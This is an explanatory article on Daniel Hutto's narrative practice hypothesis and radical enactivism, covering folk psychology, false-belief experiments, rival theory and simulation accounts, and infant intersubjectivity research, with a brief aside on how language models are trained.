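# The narrative practice hypothesis and radical enactivism's account of minds without content

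## What are folk psychology, mental content and eliminativism?

Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of making sense of what people do by citing what they believe and want. Daniel Hutto, a philosopher at the University of Wollongong in Australia, thinks children learn it when adults tell them stories about people who act for reasons and talk the stories over with them. He calls this the narrative practice hypothesis. Hutto and the philosopher Erik Myin also hold that basic cognition, such as seeing or reaching for a cup, has no content, which means that nothing in it is true or false of the world. They call this position radical enactivism.

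Both proposals bear on an older dispute about whether beliefs and desires exist. They also bear on language models, which are computer programs that learn from text and can give reasons for a character's actions without having gone through childhood.

### Reasons, attitudes and content

A woman leaves a party early, and a friend explains that she left because she thought the host had insulted her. Hutto uses nearly the same sentence as a typical case in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*. The friend mentions only a belief, but that belief would not move someone who did not mind insults. The friend must also be assuming that the woman wants not to be insulted, or wants that more than whatever the party still had to offer. Her leaving makes sense given both the belief and this desire, but not if the belief is paired instead with another desire she may well have had, such as a wish to try the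 dessert.

A reason-explanation cites a belief and a desire whose contents fit together. It can explain future actions as well as past ones. If someone says that she will head for the cabin in the woods because she wants peace and quiet, the speaker names the desire but leaves out the belief that the cabin is quiet.

Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, for instance *that the host insulted her*. A person can believe this proposition, fear it, or hope that it is false. In everyday English, "want" doesn't normally take a that-clause, but philosophers usually supply one, so wanting quiet becomes wanting that there be quiet.

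The attitude's content is what follows the "that". The content of the woman's belief may be false, because the host may have been teasing somebody else. The friend's explanation would still hold, since the woman left because of what she thought. Hutto (2008), in *Folk psychological narratives*, gives the example of Jane, who is late to a meeting because she mistakenly thought it was in a different room. Anyone who accepts that she wanted to be on time will explain the mix-up by the content of her belief.

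A state has content when it represents the world as being a certain way, which the world may or may not be. Beliefs are true or false. On the usual view, perceptual experiences are accurate or inaccurate, as when a straight stick half under water looks bent. Desires fit less neatly, because wanting quiet is neither true nor false, but what the person wants, that there be quiet, may or may not come about. Hutto and Myin accept that adult beliefs have content, but dispute that perceptual experiences like that of the stick do.

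The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) lists several rival names for folk psychology, including "commonsense psychology" and "the intentional stance", and notes that some people define it more broadly than others. Hutto's definition is narrow. For him, folk psychology in the strict sense is the practice of giving reason-explanations, so a toddler who knows that his sister wants the red cup is not yet doing it. Readers who miss this restriction will find his claim about stories much more extreme than it is.

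He also thinks adults do it less than philosophers suppose. People buy bread and stand in queues by relying on familiar roles and rules, and they turn to beliefs and desires mostly when somebody does something odd. Even then, asking the person works better than guessing from the outside. The belief-desire model also seems to handle whole classes of action badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers, who disagrees with Hutto about where folk psychology comes from, argues in *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) that these include habits and fast skilled performances.

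### Theory theory and simulation theory

Theory theory is the view that people understand minds by applying principles, much as scientists use a theory to explain the behaviour of things they cannot observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical principle: a person who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. Theory theorists think people rely on such principles even though few could state them. They disagree about where the principles come from. Jerry Fodor thought they evolved as part of a specialised mental mechanism, while Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think each child works them out from evidence and revises them as a scientist would.

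Simulation theory is the view that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what to do given the opponent's aims and beliefs, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need general principles about what makes people act, but her mind must work in roughly the same way as her opponent's. The modern view dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper arguing for it against theory theory. Many accounts now combine the two views.

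Hutto means his hypothesis to compete with both. A follow-up paper, *The narrative practice hypothesis: clarifications and implications*, explicitly treats all three as rival attempts to explain the core structure of people's competence with reasons.

### The false-belief task

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one experimental procedure, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches or hears a short scene in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

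The right answer is the cupboard. To give it, the child has to go by where Maxi believes the chocolate is rather than where it actually is. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the chocolate really? where did Maxi put it?) to check that the child followed the story.

According to the abstract reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds in the original study answered correctly in both scenes, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain most of the mistakes, because when the 4- to 6-year-olds answered incorrectly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

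Later studies have put the usual age of success at around four or five. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that performance rises from below chance to above it during the preschool years, across countries and many variations of the task. Most three-year-olds confidently point to the drawer, whereas children who were merely confused would guess and be right about half the time. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief changes at this age, contrary to some researchers' argument that young children already understand false beliefs but are confused by the tasks. Making the tasks easier raised scores but did not remove the age trend.

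Psychologists often say that a child who passes this test has acquired a "theory of mind". Hutto objects that passing shows only that the child understands belief, and understanding reasons takes more than that. His objection applies most clearly when the experimenter asks where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is. When the question is where Maxi will *look*, the answer also depends on a desire, because Maxi would not look anywhere if he did not want his chocolate. But the wording of the question already implies that desire, and children do about equally well with either version. Neither version requires them to identify the belief and the desire for themselves and fit the two together, as the friend at the party did.

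### Eliminativism

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs and desires as folk psychology conceives them. Its best-known defenders, Paul and Patricia Churchland, expect neuroscience to drop beliefs from its account of what exists, as medicine dropped demons. On this view, something in the woman's brain made her leave the party, but she had no belief that the host had insulted her.

Whether folk psychology is a theory matters to eliminativists because a theory can turn out to be entirely false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, theory theory served as the major premise of the standard eliminativist argument, with witchcraft and phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) as precedents. If folk psychology is instead a practical skill people learn through storytelling, it is harder to see what a scientific discovery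 would refute.

It is unclear how far denying that folk psychology is a theory protects it from eliminativism. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* assumes that arguments for eliminativism presuppose that folk psychology is a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminativism, however, an eliminativist needs to assume only that people have concepts of mental states, and that these concepts attribute certain properties to the states, such as causing behaviour and having content. A storyteller's concept of belief could meet that condition as easily as a theorist's.

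### Enactivism and language models

Enactivism is a family of views in cognitive science on which cognition arises through an organism's active dealings with its environment. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in reaction to the idea that a mind's main job is to build an inner picture of a world that is already there. When someone feels for a light switch in the dark, for example, each movement of the hand changes what they feel, and what they feel guides the next movement. To explain how the person finds the switch, an enactivist will look to that loop before looking for a map of the wall in the person's head.

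Many writers sympathetic to enactivism still explain cognition partly through inner representations. Hutto and Myin reject this for basic cognition, in which they count perceiving and some kinds of remembering and imagining. Their main argument is a challenge they call the Hard Problem of Content, which is to explain in natural terms how mere covariation or biological function could amount to content. They accept that content exists but say it arises with social and linguistic practice, so the woman at the party, who can talk, can have a belief that is true or false.

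A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the settings so that it better predicts each next word or piece of a word. They usually then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation.

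### Two separate claims

The narrative hypothesis came first. Hutto developed it in a series of papers from 2004 to 2007, beginning with "The Limits of Spectatorial Folk Psychology" (2004), whose title refers to the habit of treating people as onlookers who must guess at one another's minds. In 2007 he published the paper with the party example and a chapter, *Folk psychology without theory or simulation*, whose title names the views he opposed. He stated the hypothesis in full in *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008). The phrase "radical enactivism" had already appeared as the title of a 2006 collection of essays on Hutto's philosophy, but the book-length case against content in basic minds came later, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), both written with Myin. The second book takes up the question of how content gets started.

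These books make two claims, and a person can accept either and reject the other. They are easy to read as a single doctrine because one philosopher wrote or co-wrote all of them.

Hutto's 2007 argument for the narrative practice hypothesis does not rely on denying content to anybody. He starts from children who already have a practical grasp of belief and desire and asks what more they need. Even if Hutto and Myin are wrong about basic minds, and a baby's perceptions have content from the start, children might still need stories to learn how beliefs and desires combine into reasons.

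Now suppose that basic minds do lack content, and that content comes with language. A four-year-old who can talk might then work out the principles of folk psychology by weighing evidence, as Gopnik thinks, with stories playing no special part. A radical enactivist could accept that view but not Fodor's, because principles about belief and desire that are present from birth would be content before language. So the two claims are independent, but denying content does rule out some of the narrative hypothesis's rivals.

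Experiments showing that storytelling makes no difference to children's grasp of reasons would undermine the narrative practice hypothesis but not radical enactivism. A successful natural explanation of content in simple organisms would undermine only radical enactivism.

The review of *Folk Psychological Narratives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two claims in Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, one about how children develop and the other that folk psychology is a special form of narrative practice. Someone could agree that children learn from stories and still think that what they learn is a theory. This is awkward for the dispute with eliminativists, because showing that children learn folk psychology from stories would not by itself show that it is not a theory.

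## What does the narrative practice hypothesis say children learn from stories?

Hutto thinks children learn from stories how beliefs and desires combine into reasons, and how to use that pattern to make sense of a particular person. In *Folk Psychological Narratives*, he says the "normal route" to both is to encounter, with responsive carers, stories about people who act for reasons. "Normal" allows for exceptions, and he discusses one.

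Daniel Hutto uses the term "folk psychological narrative" for any account that gives someone's reasons for acting. The account may be true or invented, and it doesn't have to come from a book. For example, a father produces one when he tells his daughter that the neighbour is shouting at a van driver because he thinks the driver hit his wall and wants the driver to pay for the damage.

### Four requirements for a folk psychologist

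Hutto lists four things that anyone who practises folk psychology must have, at the very least:

1. a practical understanding of the propositional attitudes, such as believing and wanting;
2. a capacity to represent the contents of these attitudes, which that-clauses express;
3. an understanding of the principles by which the attitudes interact with one another, and with perception and emotion;
4. an ability to apply all of this sensitively, making allowances for a particular person's character and circumstances.

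A child who can tell wanting from believing and can follow that-clauses can report that a woman at a party thought the host had insulted her, and that she wants people to be polite to her. He may still not see that these two facts together explain why she left, because he does not yet know the principles by which beliefs and desires interact. If the woman usually laughs at insults, this explanation becomes doubtful, and someone who knows her will wonder what was different that evening. A person who can recite the principles but never thinks to ask this lacks the sensitivity that Hutto has in mind.

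Hutto thinks children acquire these abilities separately. He proposes that stories give them the principles and the sensitivity, but not the concepts of belief and desire. So a child who had heard no stories but could still say what other people believe would not be evidence against his hypothesis.

### Understanding belief without understanding reasons

By about the age of two, children know that different people want different things, and they can use this to make simple predictions. A girl who knows that her brother likes yoghurt can predict that he will probably take some from the fridge. Understanding a person's reason for acting requires more than knowing what the person wants. Hutto gives the example of someone who eats yoghurt for breakfast because he believes it will make him healthy, which implies that he also wants to be healthy. To understand this reason, a child has to see the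 belief and the desire as parts of one state of mind that led to the action.

Children can attribute beliefs in isolation too. They might use the simple rule that people usually believe what they sincerely say. If a girl's father says the shop is shut, she can conclude that he believes it, and guess that he also believes nobody can buy bread there. But she can't explain why he put his coat back on its hook unless she also considers what he wanted.

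Hutto therefore denies that passing a false-belief task shows mastery of folk psychology. He compares children who have just grasped belief to cooks who have all the ingredients for a cake but no instructions for mixing them. He also quotes a review by the psychologists Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis, who report that five-year-olds fail when they have to use simple knowledge of false belief to draw inferences about their own and other people's perspectives.

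His logical point seems right, since someone could know what beliefs and desires are without knowing how they combine. But it doesn't follow that children go through a stage like this. A theory theorist can reply that part of understanding belief is knowing that people act on their beliefs. If so, a child who predicts that Maxi will look in the cupboard already knows some of the principles. The five-year-olds' failures show that children still have much to learn after they pass the test, but what they have yet to learn may not be how beliefs and desires combine.

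One can accept the distinction and let each theory explain a different ability. According to *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016), theory theory more plausibly explains how children come to pass false-belief tasks, while Hutto's hypothesis better explains how people handle the variety and ambiguity of everyday life. Hutto would reject this compromise, because he complains in the notes to his 2008 paper that neither theory theorists nor simulation theorists can adequately explain how children acquire the concept of belief.

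### What children can do before stories help them

His own explanation begins with babies, who respond to other people's faces, voices and movements without attributing beliefs or desires to them. By the age of two, children know what would satisfy a particular desire and how desires are connected with emotions, so they can see that a boy who wanted the red cup will be cross if he gets the blue one.

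Language matters more for belief. In the 2008 book, Hutto separates intentional attitudes, in which a creature is directed at something, from propositional attitudes, which have content. A baby reaching for a cup has an intentional attitude towards it but does not believe *that the cup is empty*. Tobias Schlicht, who reviewed the book in 2010, thinks this may be its most central distinction. On Hutto's view, only creatures that understand sentences can have attitudes with content, so children need that-clauses before they can attribute beliefs to anyone. In the 2007 paper, Hutto suggests children probably pick up these clauses from conversations about people and why they act.

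The book therefore makes the concept of belief depend on language as well. In her review, Deborah Tollefsen summarises the view as saying that children come to understand propositional attitudes only when they master linguistic constructions and practices, and then learn about reasons by engaging with narratives. Hutto (2003), in *Folk Psychological Narratives and the Case of Autism*, had already described how conversation could give children that understanding of propositional attitudes. He starts from the fact that an unsatisfied desire is easy to see, as when a toddler watches her sister stretch for a biscuit she can't reach. A false belief is harder to see, because two people can look at the same closed box when only one of them knows that somebody has emptied it. To understand the mistake, the child has to realise that the other person has a perspective of her own.

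Hutto borrows the next step from the psychologist Paul Harris, who thinks children learn about perspectives by talking. In conversation, people repeatedly tell each other things they didn't know and correct each other's misunderstandings. Harris says that most children do not take part in this exchange until their third year. This would explain why, in research by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, children began to comment on unfulfilled desires about six months before false beliefs.

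The delay fits Hutto's account, but it fits others too. Van Cleave and Gauker, in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, treat attributing desires as an extension of giving commands, and attributing beliefs as an extension of making assertions. They also expect talk about desire to come first. They try to settle a dispute between Jill de Villiers, who thinks children need to master that-clauses to succeed at false-belief tasks, and Josef Perner, who thinks they need to understand multiple perspectives. Hutto doesn't have to choose between these abilities, since his sequence includes both.

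By the time stories about reasons become useful to a child, she has already learned a great deal from ordinary conversation. Critics suspect that this must include everything the stories could teach her. In *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice*, Gallagher and Hutto (2008) reply that engaging with stories builds on earlier forms of interaction and does not require a theory of mind.

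### Little Red Riding Hood

To show what a story can teach, Hutto quotes a summary of "Little Red Riding Hood" by the psychologist Angeline Lillard. The girl hears from a woodcutter that her grandmother is sick. She wants to make her grandmother feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she takes one through the woods to her grandmother's house. There she mistakes the wolf in the bed for her grandmother. When she realises it is a wolf, she runs away in fright because she knows wolves can hurt people. The wolf wants to eat her and chases her.

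The same pattern of belief, desire and action turns up three times in this short passage:

| Action | Desire | Belief | Other things that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl takes a basket to her grandmother | That her grandmother feel better | That treats will help | She is a kind child, and the woodcutter has told her the news |
| The girl runs away | Left unstated: that nothing hurt her | That this is a wolf, and that wolves can hurt people | She is frightened, and has only just discovered her mistake |
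| The wolf runs after her | That he eat the girl | Left unstated: that he can catch her | He has been lying in wait in the bed |

The belief-desire template stays the same across rows and stories. Its contents vary, and so do the things in the last column, which Hutto thinks children need to learn about just as much. A selfish girl could hear the same news, also believe that treats would help, and eat them herself. A suspicious girl might look harder at the figure in the bed. From many such stories, children learn that character, history and circumstances can change what someone wants or believes, and get some hints about how.

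A belief and a desire that fit together don't always make an action intelligible. In the 2003 paper, Hutto imagines explaining why he swallowed an acorn by saying that he wanted to eat acorns and believed that this was one. The explanation fits the template and may even be true, but it hardly helps anyone understand what he did. They would need to know why he wanted to eat acorns, such as to settle a lost bet or to live on what he could find in the forest.

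Philosophers often set complications aside by saying that someone who wants a glass of water, and believes there is some in the fridge downstairs, will go downstairs if he is rational and other things are equal. Hutto agrees, but points out that people mostly want an explanation when other things are not equal. He thinks stories prepare children for these cases because the characters have habits, flaws and past choices. He admits that characters in nursery tales are simple compared with Madame Bovary, but thinks they are good enough for children to start with.

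### The story and the telling

"Narrative" can mean a story or the act of telling it. Charles Perrault and the Brothers Grimm each published a version of Red Riding Hood, and each version is a narrative in the first sense. A mother who reads one aloud to her son at bedtime is narrating, which is the second sense. As she reads, they both attend to the same story, whose characters are not in the room.

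In the notes to his 2008 paper, Hutto requires only that a story be a complex linguistic representation of at least two events in a temporal sequence, whose connection is not merely logical. The story of a balloon drifting on a windy day would qualify, although nobody would learn anything about reasons from it. Children start with picture books that show only objects, emotions and actions, and gradually move on to stories about characters with more complicated states of mind. According to Hutto, most children are well into storytelling of the relevant kind by age three or four.

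Children also get practice and correction when adults tell them stories. Carers point out what a character thinks or feels, and ask questions such as "Why do you think X did that?" If a boy says that Red Riding Hood went up to the bed because she wanted to see the wolf, his mother can remind him that she thought the wolf was her grandmother. He has to explain the action himself, and he learns at once what was wrong with his explanation. Adults also put on voices, act out reactions and hint at motives that the text doesn't mention.

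Tollefsen suspects that children learn about reasons mostly from the carer who reads with them. When she looked through her own children's books, she found few mentions of reasons. The books about Curious George, a monkey who keeps getting into trouble, describe what George does and sometimes mention that he is scared, but they don't say that he climbed the tree because he believed one thing and wanted another. She argues that if a child learns about reasons from such a book, it must be through the adult who asks why George did it and corrects the answer.

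Hutto can accept much of this, because his hypothesis is about a practice in which the adult takes part. He can also say that the adult's explanation of why George climbed the tree is itself a folk psychological narrative. But this reply makes the hypothesis much less distinctive. If every remark about someone's reasons counts as a narrative, the hypothesis comes close to the claim that children learn about reasons by hearing and discussing them, which many people who see nothing special in stories would accept.

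### Could a simple pattern learner find the template?

Jerry Fodor and Peter Carruthers, among others, have suggested that the principles of folk psychology must be innate, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from scratch, so they must be born with some knowledge of it. Alvin Goldman, a simulation theorist, has doubted that many children have mothers who utter the platitudes of folk psychology.

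Hutto agrees that parents don't usually tell children that people do what they believe will get them what they want. He thinks they don't need to, because the pattern is plain in the stories. He invites the reader to replace the mental verbs in the Red Riding Hood passage with neutral symbols, which would give something like "she A's to make her grandmother feel better, and she B's that a basket of treats will help, so she brings one". A child who encountered enough sentences like this could notice that A and B repeatedly appear together before an action. The child would then have a template to fill in with whatever a particular person wants and believes.

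He adds that connectionist networks could explain how the brain does this. A connectionist network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by changing the strengths of the connections, without being given explicit rules. Jeffrey Elman had shown that such networks can learn to distinguish nouns from verbs and can learn grammatical relations that hold across embedded clauses. Hutto quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz's verdict that "a dumb pattern detector can pick up on structural relations". Since the belief-desire template is simpler than even the most basic syntax, Hutto concludes that the brain would learn it easily.

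In 2007 this was a conjecture. Hutto did not describe a network that had learned reason-explanation from stories, and he said he had no precise data on how many such stories children hear. Elman's results make it plausible that a simple learner could find the template if the stories display it clearly, but critics dispute that they do. In *Limited engagements and narrative extensions*, Hutto responds to the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe, who claims that the structures children would need to learn do not appear in the relevant narratives. Tollefsen's search of her bookshelf gives Ratcliffe some support.

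The Red Riding Hood example is also less typical than it looks. Lillard wrote her summary for an article on how people understand minds, and it contains bracketed comments such as "beliefs and desires lead to actions". A parent might just say that Red Riding Hood set off with a basket because her grandmother was ill. Even Lillard's summary leaves out the desire when the girl runs away, and the belief when the wolf chases her. A learner would have to find the template in examples that omit some of the beliefs and desires, which may well be possible but is harder than the exercise with neutral symbols suggests.

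Finding the template would not be enough to understand it. A learner that knew only that A and B go together would not know that A is wanting and B is believing. On Hutto's account, children avoid this problem because they already have a practical grasp of both when they start learning from stories.

### Rules, theories and simulations

Hutto allows an exception to the "normal route" for people who learn folk psychology as a set of rules. He cites reports that some autistic people work out generalisations about others by observation, memorise them, and use them to calculate what someone is probably thinking. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, who is autistic and says she learned this way, has compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars. Hutto takes the lasting awkwardness that such people report as a sign that rules can't replace the practical skill that stories give. Comparing them with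 people who learned from stories can't establish this, because autistic people differ from others in ways that begin long before storytelling, and Hutto says that the feeling of estrangement has deeper roots. If the reports are accurate, however, they show that people can learn the principles of folk psychology without learning them from stories.

Theory theorists don't usually claim that children memorise rules, so Hutto needs a separate argument against them. He accepts that folk psychology has a framework and that people can use it to explain new cases, but he denies that this makes it a theory. Chess also has a framework, and nobody can understand what a bishop is without knowing how it moves, but players didn't postulate bishops to explain observations, the way physicists postulated electrons.

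Hutto also uses the order in which children learn things to argue against one version of theory theory, which holds that the words "belief" and "desire" get their meaning entirely from the principles that connect them. Children understand desire before belief, and on Hutto's account they understand both before they know how the two combine. They could hardly do this if the meaning of each word depended wholly on those principles. A theory theorist might answer that a two-year-old has a cruder concept of desire and replaces it later, as scientists have sometimes replaced a concept while keeping the word.

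Schlicht asks why folk psychology should not be called a theory if it is a framework of rules. Hutto gives part of the answer in the notes to the 2008 paper, where he says that children acquire practical knowledge and that any suggestion of a body of principles for them to use is "merely a trick of grammar". This clearly separates him from Fodor, but it is less clear how he differs from Gopnik, because a child who picks up a general template from many examples looks quite like a child who forms a theory from them. Hutto insists that the child does not distil general rules from the stories, but it is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether she does.

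Hutto has a different objection to simulation theory. The chess player who imagines being in her opponent's position relies on her own ability to turn beliefs and desires into decisions. Hutto objects that this takes for granted the principles connecting beliefs and desires to decisions, because her mind must already follow them. A simulation theorist may reply that people plainly do make decisions this way, and that the theory is about how they use this ability. But the chess player also has to know that her opponent may see the board differently. In the 2003 paper, Hutto argues that simulation presupposes this awareness of other perspectives and so can't explain it.

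Hutto allows something like simulation a supporting role. Jane Heal uses the term co-cognition for working out what someone else will conclude by thinking about the same subject matter. For example, if a friend believes that all the shops close at six and that it is now seven, anyone who knows this can work out that the friend believes the shops are shut. Hutto accepts that people do this, but he points out that it leads only from thoughts to further thoughts. Heal herself offers it as an account of predicting thoughts, not of explaining behaviour.

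Hutto's strongest complaint is that both rival theories leave sensitivity to particular cases largely unexplained, because they just add that their principles hold only when other things are equal. The complaint is reasonable, but his own account of this sensitivity is not very detailed either. He says that stories give children an initial sense of which background facts can matter, but he does not explain how a child applies what they learn from "Little Red Riding Hood" to a neighbour who has stopped saying hello.

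### Asking for reasons and giving them

In *The limits of spectatorial folk psychology*, Hutto (2004) defends an approach that starts from people's dealings with one another rather than from an onlooker's guesses. In the 2007 paper, Hutto argues that guesses about reasons are least likely to be right when people most need them. If a man leaves a party at midnight, his friends can guess that he is tired, but they hardly need an explanation. They badly want one if he leaves after five minutes through a window, but what they know about parties won't help them much.

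The best way to find out why someone did something is to ask them. They know things about their situation that the asker doesn't, and the asker can follow up on anything puzzling in the answer. Hutto calls this a truism and doesn't cite an experiment comparing asking with working out the reason unaided. He grants that asking is not foolproof, and people sometimes lie or give a reason that sounds better than the real one. Because people explain themselves when asked, children need to learn how to follow other people's explanations and what to mention in their own. Discussing questions like "Why did he do that?" at story time gives them practice at both.

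Gregory Currie, a philosopher sympathetic to simulation theory, has objected that most of these explanations aren't narratives. If a woman is asked why she went out and says "to get milk", her answer doesn't sound like a story, and it doesn't seem to meet Hutto's own condition that a narrative describe at least two events.

In the notes to his 2008 paper, Hutto replies that her answer, "to get milk", is the most relevant part of a much longer story. She has finished the milk, she wants some for the morning, and she believes the corner shop is still open. She leaves this out because the listener can easily fill it in. The acorn example fits this reply. "To eat an acorn" is just as short and names a goal just as clearly, but it puzzles the listener because few people know a longer story that it would fit into.

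Currie need not be convinced by this reply, because the listener might be filling the gaps with general knowledge about milk and shops instead of with a story. The reply also causes trouble for Hutto's claims that children learn from ordinary conversations, which he counts as narratives, and that the belief-desire pattern is plain in what they hear. If adults normally leave out most of the pattern because other adults can supply it, a three-year-old who can't yet supply it will often hear only "to get milk". She may need someone to tell her the rest, or to ask her what she thinks it is.

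## How do infants deal with other people before they can explain reasons?

A child listening to a story on her father's lap can already follow his finger to the wolf on the page, hear that his growl is playful, and glance up to check that he is looking at the picture too. Gallagher and Hutto deny that this takes a theory of mind. They draw on interaction theory, which holds that people first understand others through bodily engagement and perception, not by inferring hidden mental states.

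The philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed the view in 2001, and he and Hutto describe three stages. Babies first respond to faces, voices and movements. Around their first birthday they begin to pay attention to things together with other people, and later they learn to follow and tell stories. On this account, a child can go through the first two stages without attributing a belief to anyone.

Gallagher (2008), in *Understanding Others*, complains that the standard false-belief tests hide these early abilities because they make the child a spectator. A three-year-old who gives the wrong answer about Maxi never interacts with him, but she does interact with the experimenter, and she usually understands quite well what the experimenter wants her to do.

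### Faces, voices and timing

In their first year, infants have face-to-face, emotionally responsive exchanges with their carers, which the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen called "primary intersubjectivity". A mother smiles and talks, her baby coos and waves, and each adjusts to the other's timing. The baby responds to the smile and the tone of voice without needing to suppose that her mother believes anything.

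These abilities develop quickly. In the studies Gallagher cites, infants of five to seven months detect when a face and a voice express the same emotion, and at nine months they follow another person's eyes. At ten to eleven months they can tell where one intentional action ends and the next begins in continuous behaviour, for example when someone picks up a towel and then hangs it on a rail.

The best-known experiment on face-to-face exchanges between infants and adults is the still-face procedure, which Edward Tronick and his colleagues described in 1978. A mother plays normally with her baby for a few minutes, keeps looking at the baby with a blank, motionless face for a couple more, and then starts playing again. During the blank period, babies typically smile less, look away and become upset, often after trying to get her to respond. A 2009 meta-analysis by Judi Mesman and colleagues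 confirmed the pattern.

However, a still face is motionless as well as unresponsive, and babies might simply dislike motionless faces.

Lynne Murray and Trevarthen removed this difference in a 1985 study. They put mother and baby in separate rooms, where each saw the other on a live video link. Then they replayed to the baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session. The smiles and voice were the same, but they no longer fitted what the baby was doing. Infants of six to twelve weeks looked away more and seemed puzzled or distressed.

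Murray and Trevarthen tested only a handful of infants, and the replay came after the live exchange, so the babies may have been getting tired. Philippe Rochat and colleagues failed to find the effect in 1998. A year later Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues restored the live picture after the replay to rule out tiredness, and reported that two-month-olds did react to the replay. Babies probably notice the timing of a carer's responses within the first few months, but it is less certain that they do at eight weeks.

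The evidence from newborns is weaker. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Gallagher relies on this finding when he says that newborns see faces in enough detail to imitate them. In a much larger study published in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues showed 11 gestures and other displays to 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The babies stuck out their tongues at an adult who was doing so, but they did it just as readily in response to some of the other displays.

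Meltzoff and several colleagues objected to the procedure and argued that the data did contain signs of tongue imitation. A later meta-analysis found a positive average effect, but its size depended on which research group ran the experiments. Interaction theorists don't need newborn imitation, because they can still cite the still-face results, which come from slightly older babies. Without it, however, they lose a reason to think that babies are attuned to other people's bodies from birth.

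### Sharing attention to things

Between about nine and fourteen months, babies start to bring objects into their exchanges with other people. A baby looks at a toy, looks at her father to see whether he is looking at it too, and looks back at the toy. She also learns to point. Psychologists call this joint attention, and Trevarthen and Penelope Hubley called this stage "secondary intersubjectivity".

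The surroundings now help the child understand what people are doing. She can see that her father intends to open the door, or that he can see her but not the cat behind him. In Gallagher's adult example, someone standing at a locked door reaches for keys, and the door and keys reveal the intention as much as anything an onlooker might suppose about the person's mind.

At 18 months, children can also act on an intention that they haven't seen anyone carry out. In a study by Meltzoff, an adult tried to do something with a toy, such as pull it apart, and failed each time. Toddlers who had watched this often took the toy and completed the action. They were copying what the adult was trying to do, which they could recognize without knowing what the adult believed.

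A theory theorist will say that these toddlers have attributed a desire to the adult. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes children's understanding of mental states as progressing gradually from basic desires to false beliefs, and a child who finishes an adult's failed action seems to be at the start of that progression. Gallagher accepts that the child knows what the adult wants, and denies only that this desire is hidden behind the behaviour and has to be inferred. The two sides agree about most of what one-year-olds can do, so their dispute is mainly about how the children do it.

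The third stage, narrative competence, builds on these abilities. Like Hutto, Gallagher thinks that familiar roles are usually enough to understand what people are doing, and he adds that children learn these roles from scripts and short stories. When roles aren't enough, as when a cashier starts dancing on the counter, stories about reasons help. Gallagher says that people may then theorise or simulate. He concedes a little more to the rival theories than Hutto, who thinks it is best to ask the cashier.

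The earlier stages continue after the later ones begin. Gallagher thinks adults still understand one another mostly through expression, gesture and shared surroundings.

### Can people see what others feel and intend?

Interaction theorists say that people often perceive emotions and intentions directly. Max Scheler had already written that we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter, and Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that he generally saw another person's fear rather than surmising it. Gallagher acknowledges that people hide their feelings, behaviour is often ambiguous, and perception can mislead. He claims only that in most everyday encounters, perception gives people much of what they need to know about each other.

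This is hard to dispute as a description of experience. When a man slams a door and shouts, it seems to his daughter that she sees his anger without having to work it out. Critics reply that her experience doesn't show how her brain recognizes his anger. Mitchell Herschbach and Shannon Spaulding have both argued that theory theory and simulation theory are largely about unconscious processes, which introspection can't rule out. Similarly, we see a cup on a table as solid without any effort, yet vision scientists explain this by processes that compute its shape from shading and the slight differences between the images in the two eyes.

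Gallagher accepts that his appeal to experience counts only against theories of conscious inference or simulation. His separate argument against unconscious simulation concerns mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Some simulation theorists think this activity is an unconscious simulation of the other person. According to Gallagher, simulating means using one's own mind as a model and pretending that its states are someone else's. He argues that mirror neuron activity involves neither, because other people's actions trigger it automatically and it doesn't distinguish between "I" and "you".

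Simulation theorists could drop these requirements and say that simulating someone just means being in a matching state. Gallagher answers by describing someone who happily picks up an insect while he looks on in disgust and gestures as if to push it away. He has no trouble understanding the other person, even though their feelings and movements don't match. This is a good reason not to equate simulation with matching.

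It doesn't count against theory theory, which never required a match. Gallagher quotes a description of this kind of perception as "fast, automatic, irresistible and highly stimulus-driven", and Jerry Fodor could say the same of the innate mechanism he believes in. Evidence that infants respond quickly and without reflection therefore can't show whether interaction theory or Fodor's view is right.

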